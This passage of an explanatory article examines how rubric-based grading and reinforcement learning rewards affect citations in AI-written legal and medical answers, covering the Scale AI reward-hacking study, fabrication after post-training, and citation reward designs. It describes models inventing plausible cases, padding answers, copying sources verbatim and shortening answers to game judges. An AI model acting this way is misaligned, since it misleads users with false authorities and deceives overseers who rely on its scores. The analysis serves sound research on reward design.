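If a rubric accepts *Glik* or another case that establishes the same right, the expert means that one good case is enough. Splitting the alternatives into two criteria would require an answer to cite both. The expert should put the case and the rule it supports in separate criteria, but keep the acceptable cases together in one criterion.

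With separate criteria, an evaluator can also check citations strictly without risking the credit for correct content. A judge can grade the deadline using the answer and the rubric, while a program or an expert looks up the case. If the checker wrongly rejects the case, the answer loses 4 points but keeps the 15 for content. All-pass grading removes this protection, because an answer that meets only one half of a split "and" criterion still fails.

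Separate criteria don't make the citation verdict more accurate. X's invented case still earns 4 points under mention credit, and the evaluator still has to decide whether to open the source. The evaluator also has to decide how many points citations deserve, and that choice alone reversed the order of Y and Z.

Splitting a criterion can also separate a claim from its source. The answer that credits § 544.42 with the deadline and mentions § 145.682 elsewhere can pass both halves even though it cites the wrong statute for the deadline. Harvey's sourcing points avoid this by naming the statement that needs a source. A Minnesota version would have one criterion for the 180-day deadline and another for "supports the 180-day deadline with a source that contains it". A judge can mark the first without looking anything up, but needs the source, or the expert's account of it, to mark the second.

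This arrangement creates a smaller problem for Z. Because Z omits the deadline, it can't cite a source for it, so it loses both sets of points for one omission. Harvey's source score avoids this by counting only the correct statements an answer makes. But an answer can then get a perfect source score by making a single well-supported statement, so the source score is useful only alongside the content score.

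Some questions don't allow a grader to separate the content of an answer from the authority it cites. If a lawyer asks which decision controls when the 180 days begin, *Firkus* is both the content of the answer and its authority. An answer that invents a case gets the content wrong, so there is no correct content to credit. The separation is usually easier in medicine, where a doctor can judge a recommended dose without knowing which guideline the answer cites. But it is also difficult when the question is what the 2026 cholesterol guideline recommends, because the answer is wrong if the recommendation isn't in the guideline, even if the treatment would help the patient.

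## What models learn when citations earn reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. If a judge accepts an invented case in a benchmark, one answer gets a few points it didn't earn. The same mistake during training also affects later answers, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward for each attempt. With a rubric, each round has four steps:

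1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge marks each answer against the rubric, and the weighted score becomes that answer's reward.
3. A program compares each reward with the average for that question.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely.

A common version of this method, called GRPO, measures how far each answer stands out from its group:

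advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model wrote the three Minnesota answers from the previous section in one round. X gets the law right but invents a case, Y gets the law right and cites nothing, and Z has sound citations but omits the 180-day deadline. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group average.

| Scoring rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
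| Mention credit | +0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Support check | +0.11 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Support check, minus 6 points for a fabricated citation | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.07 |

Mention credit makes answers like X, with its invented case, more likely. So does a support check without a penalty, because X still has the most content. As Zhu and colleagues point out, GRPO gives every part of an answer the same advantage, so rewarding the correct deadline also reinforces the invented case. Over many rounds this effect should roughly cancel out, since answers with the same content and no invented case score just as well. The 6-point penalty makes answers like X less likely but makes answers like Z, which leaves out the deadline, more likely.

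### Why naming a source is the easier way to earn points

Finding a case that supports a claim takes several searches and may fail, whereas a model can always produce a plausible name. Suppose a model that searches finds a supporting case for 60% of questions. The checker is the illustrative one from the previous section, which catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. These are the average points for a criterion worth 4:

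| What the model does | Mention credit | Support check | Support check with 6-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, and cites a case only if it finds one | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Invents a case | 4.0 | 0.8 | −4.0 |
| Cites nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under mention credit, a model earns more reward by inventing a case than by looking for one. If answers with invented cases score well, training makes invented cases more common, even if the model hasn't worked out that they are rewarded and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

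A support check makes searching the best choice. But a model that searches and finds nothing still scores higher on average by inventing a case than by citing nothing, because the checker misses one in five invented cases. In this example, any penalty above 1 point removes that incentive.

### Scale AI's experiment with weak and strong judges

Reward hacking happens when a model scores better on a measure while getting worse at what the measure stands for. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested for it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in a round.

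In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The two runs were otherwise identical. The strong judge costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers often choose weak ones.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, served as the reference. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer 300 test questions per field and identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. They then calculated the share of this new credit, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

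| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | stayed at 15% to 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | stayed at 19% to 28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of the medical criteria, as judged by the panel's majority. That rate might well be acceptable in a benchmark, but by the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave was for criteria that every panel member judged the answer to have failed.

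Some of the increase may be noise. An inconsistent judge will, by chance, pass some criteria it failed before, and these passes make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so noise can't easily explain the whole result. Two larger versions of the model, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed much the same increase.

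Results were similar on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not use in training. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. A developer who watched only the weak judge's scores would have seen no reason to stop at step 200.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel consists of models. On a separate set of answers, the panel's unanimous rejections matched the failing marks of medical and science experts fairly well, with an F1 of about 0.80. The panel used the same grading prompt as the training judges and could not open sources. If an answer cited an invented study that all the judges found plausible, the credit would have counted as correct.

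### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three classes. The right-hand column gives a citation error of the same kind from the Minnesota example.

| Judge's error | Share of cases | A similar error with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes an answer that meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the answer to cite § 145.682 and apply its deadline. The answer only names the section. |
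| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a source that supports the deadline. The judge infers support because the source looks suitable. |
| Accepts the right topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires a case on when the 180 days begin. The answer cites *Rygwall*, which only quotes the affidavit requirement. |

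The citation examples are an inference. The study did not separate criteria about citations from other criteria, so it doesn't show how often any of these errors involves a cited authority.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. A better judge therefore reduces all three kinds without eliminating any.

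Splitting compound criteria would help with the first kind of error. It would not help when the judge infers that a source supports a claim, because the judge can confirm that only by reading the source.

### When the judge applies an incomplete rubric correctly

A model can also raise its score by meeting criteria that leave out part of what makes an answer good. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those it gave after medical training under the strong judge. On 500 questions, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time without it.

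These are the ratings the panel gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the rubrics' weighting. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share the model met rose from 27.6% before training to 42.5% afterwards. Criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, and the share met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

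The ratings probably overstate the loss of quality because the panel was instructed to count false claims. A long answer could therefore get a lower mark for correctness than a short one with the same error rate. As answers to a given question met more of the content criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed.

A criterion such as "cites a relevant case" rewards an answer for including a citation, so a rubric full of such criteria encourages longer lists of authorities, all of which someone has to check. Longer lists also contain more bad citations, even if the error rate stays the same. If 10% of a model's citations are bad, an answer with 20 citations contains two bad ones on average, four times as many as an answer with five.

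HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on content and 22.5% on avoiding faults. On its questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with different weights.

### Whether training makes models invent citations

The Scale AI study shows how a lenient judge affects rubric scores in general. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied citations directly, using 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research. Some questions were about well-known sources, some about obscure ones, and some about sources that don't exist.

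Naboulsi compared versions of open-weight models saved at different stages of development. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Across 12 versions, post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%.

Asking for citations made the difference larger. The request raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models, but the three original base models invented fewer citations when asked. The gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more versions. Length doesn't explain it, because asking for sources raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an equally long answer. (The analysis Naboulsi had registered in advance put this difference at 12.6 points.)

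Naboulsi also built a simple evaluator that judged answers only by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because those answers had more citations. A judge that gives points for each plausible authority would similarly favor answers that cite more.

None of this shows that rewards caused the fabrication. A model trained to follow instructions might invent sources because the user asked for some. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where inventing a source was most tempting, but it didn't. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

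### Rewards for naming sources and for supporting claims

Several teams have trained research agents with rewards for citations, usually paying for both presence and support. One part of the reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* shows what payment for presence looks like:

citation format reward = Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Q is high if the cited source numbers match material the agent retrieved and the cited passages are more than a few words long. The value of d depends on how well the citations are spread through the answer, and n rises with the number of different sources, up to six. An agent with three good sources can gain about 0.1 by adding three more from its search results, even if they support nothing. It can't gain anything by inventing a source, because the source number has to match a retrieved one.

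Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used a citation reward that gave 40% for valid source numbers and 60% for relevance and support, as judged by a model. If every claim in an answer cites a real but irrelevant source, the answer still gets 40% of the citation reward. They also gave a small separate reward for format, part of it for including at least one citation. The format reward soon reached its maximum and contributed little after that. Once every answer contains a citation, a reward for having one can't distinguish good answers from bad.

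Over the whole period of reinforcement learning, the agent's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the citation reward, which Shao and colleagues used for only the first 650 steps of the main run.

To find out whether the reward still mattered after that, they continued training from step 650 in two ways:

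| Training from step 650 to 1,300 | Scientific questions | HealthBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the citation reward | 86.4 | 42.7 | 60.6 |
| Without it | 86.7 | 44.7 | 61.2 |

Dropping the reward did no harm. But both runs started from a model that had already trained with it, so the result doesn't show that the reward was unnecessary from the beginning. The comparison also doesn't report citation quality separately.

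*MCite-RL* (2026), a method for agents that search multimodal sources, showed a clearer benefit from rewarding citations. Citation precision rose slightly and soon levelled off without the reward. When the reward was included, both citations and answers improved, even on types of material the agent had not trained on.

Dr.Credit, the training method by Zhu and colleagues, bases 70% of the reward for the final report on a rubric and 15% on citations. Of that 15%, 6 percentage points are for valid source numbers and 9 are for whether the sources support the claims. Their main experiment can't show what the citation reward achieved, because the comparison model also received it.

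They did test a reward for finding evidence. Whenever the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with what the agent has already found for each criterion. The page earns nothing if it adds nothing, 0.2 for a partial contribution and 0.5 for a strong one. Searches earn credit for leading to useful pages and for relevant evidence in the results themselves.

The average score on four research benchmarks was 52.4 before reinforcement learning, 58.2 with the report reward alone and 61.7 with the extra credit for evidence. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the judge from considering earlier evidence, scores on three of the benchmarks fell by an average of 3.0 points, probably because the agent could earn credit for finding the same evidence again.

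This approach rewards the agent for the search itself when it searches well, which reduces the incentive to name a plausible source instead of finding one. However, the benchmarks measure the quality of research reports, so they don't show that the agent's citations became more reliable.

None of these experiments compares two models trained identically except that one received mention credit and the other a support check. The argument that mention credit teaches models to invent authorities therefore relies on the incentives, Scale AI's results for criteria in general, and Naboulsi's comparison of existing models.

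### When strict checks make answers shorter

The experiment closest to that missing comparison rewarded supported statements instead of citations. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small open-weight models on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents to consult. One reward gave an answer 1 if a judge found every sentence supported by the documents or by reliable general knowledge, and 0 otherwise. Another depended only on how well the answer covered the points in a rubric. A mixed reward gave 50% for support, 40% for coverage and 10% for beating an answer from the original model.

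| Model and reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
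| Coverage only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Mixed | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Models rewarded only for coverage wrote long answers that almost always contained unsupported statements. When only support was rewarded, the share of fully supported answers roughly doubled or more, but the models left out much of what the question required. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answers too short to judge.

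An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers, because every sentence is another chance to fail. The model can raise its reward by checking its facts or by saying less, and saying less is easier. If it left the 180-day deadline out of a legal answer to avoid getting it wrong, the answer would do well under this rule.

The mixed reward improved both support and coverage in both models, although it produced fewer fully supported answers than the support-only reward. An even split between support and coverage worked particularly well for the DeepSeek model. With that split, 49.9% of answers were fully supported, almost as many as with support alone, and coverage was 0.457, so giving partial credit for content evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

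Even a support check that works can reward the wrong behaviour. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies its sources word for word to raise citation precision. The sources fully support every copied sentence, but the answer may explain nothing. During training, the researchers had a model compare the agent's answers and write new criteria, including some that penalise habits like this.

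Leung and colleagues warn that training with a checker that wrongly rejects sound citations could teach models to hedge or to cite too little. They did not train any models to test this.

Penalizing rejected citations makes these mistakes more harmful. Suppose a sound citation earns 4 points if the checker accepts it and loses 6 if the checker rejects it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, which rejected 47% of the sound citations in the comparison by Leung and colleagues, a model would lose 0.7 points on average by citing a sound source, so it would do better to cite nothing. With GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected 18%, it would gain about 2.2 points. At these values, citing sound sources loses points on average if the checker rejects more than 40% of them.
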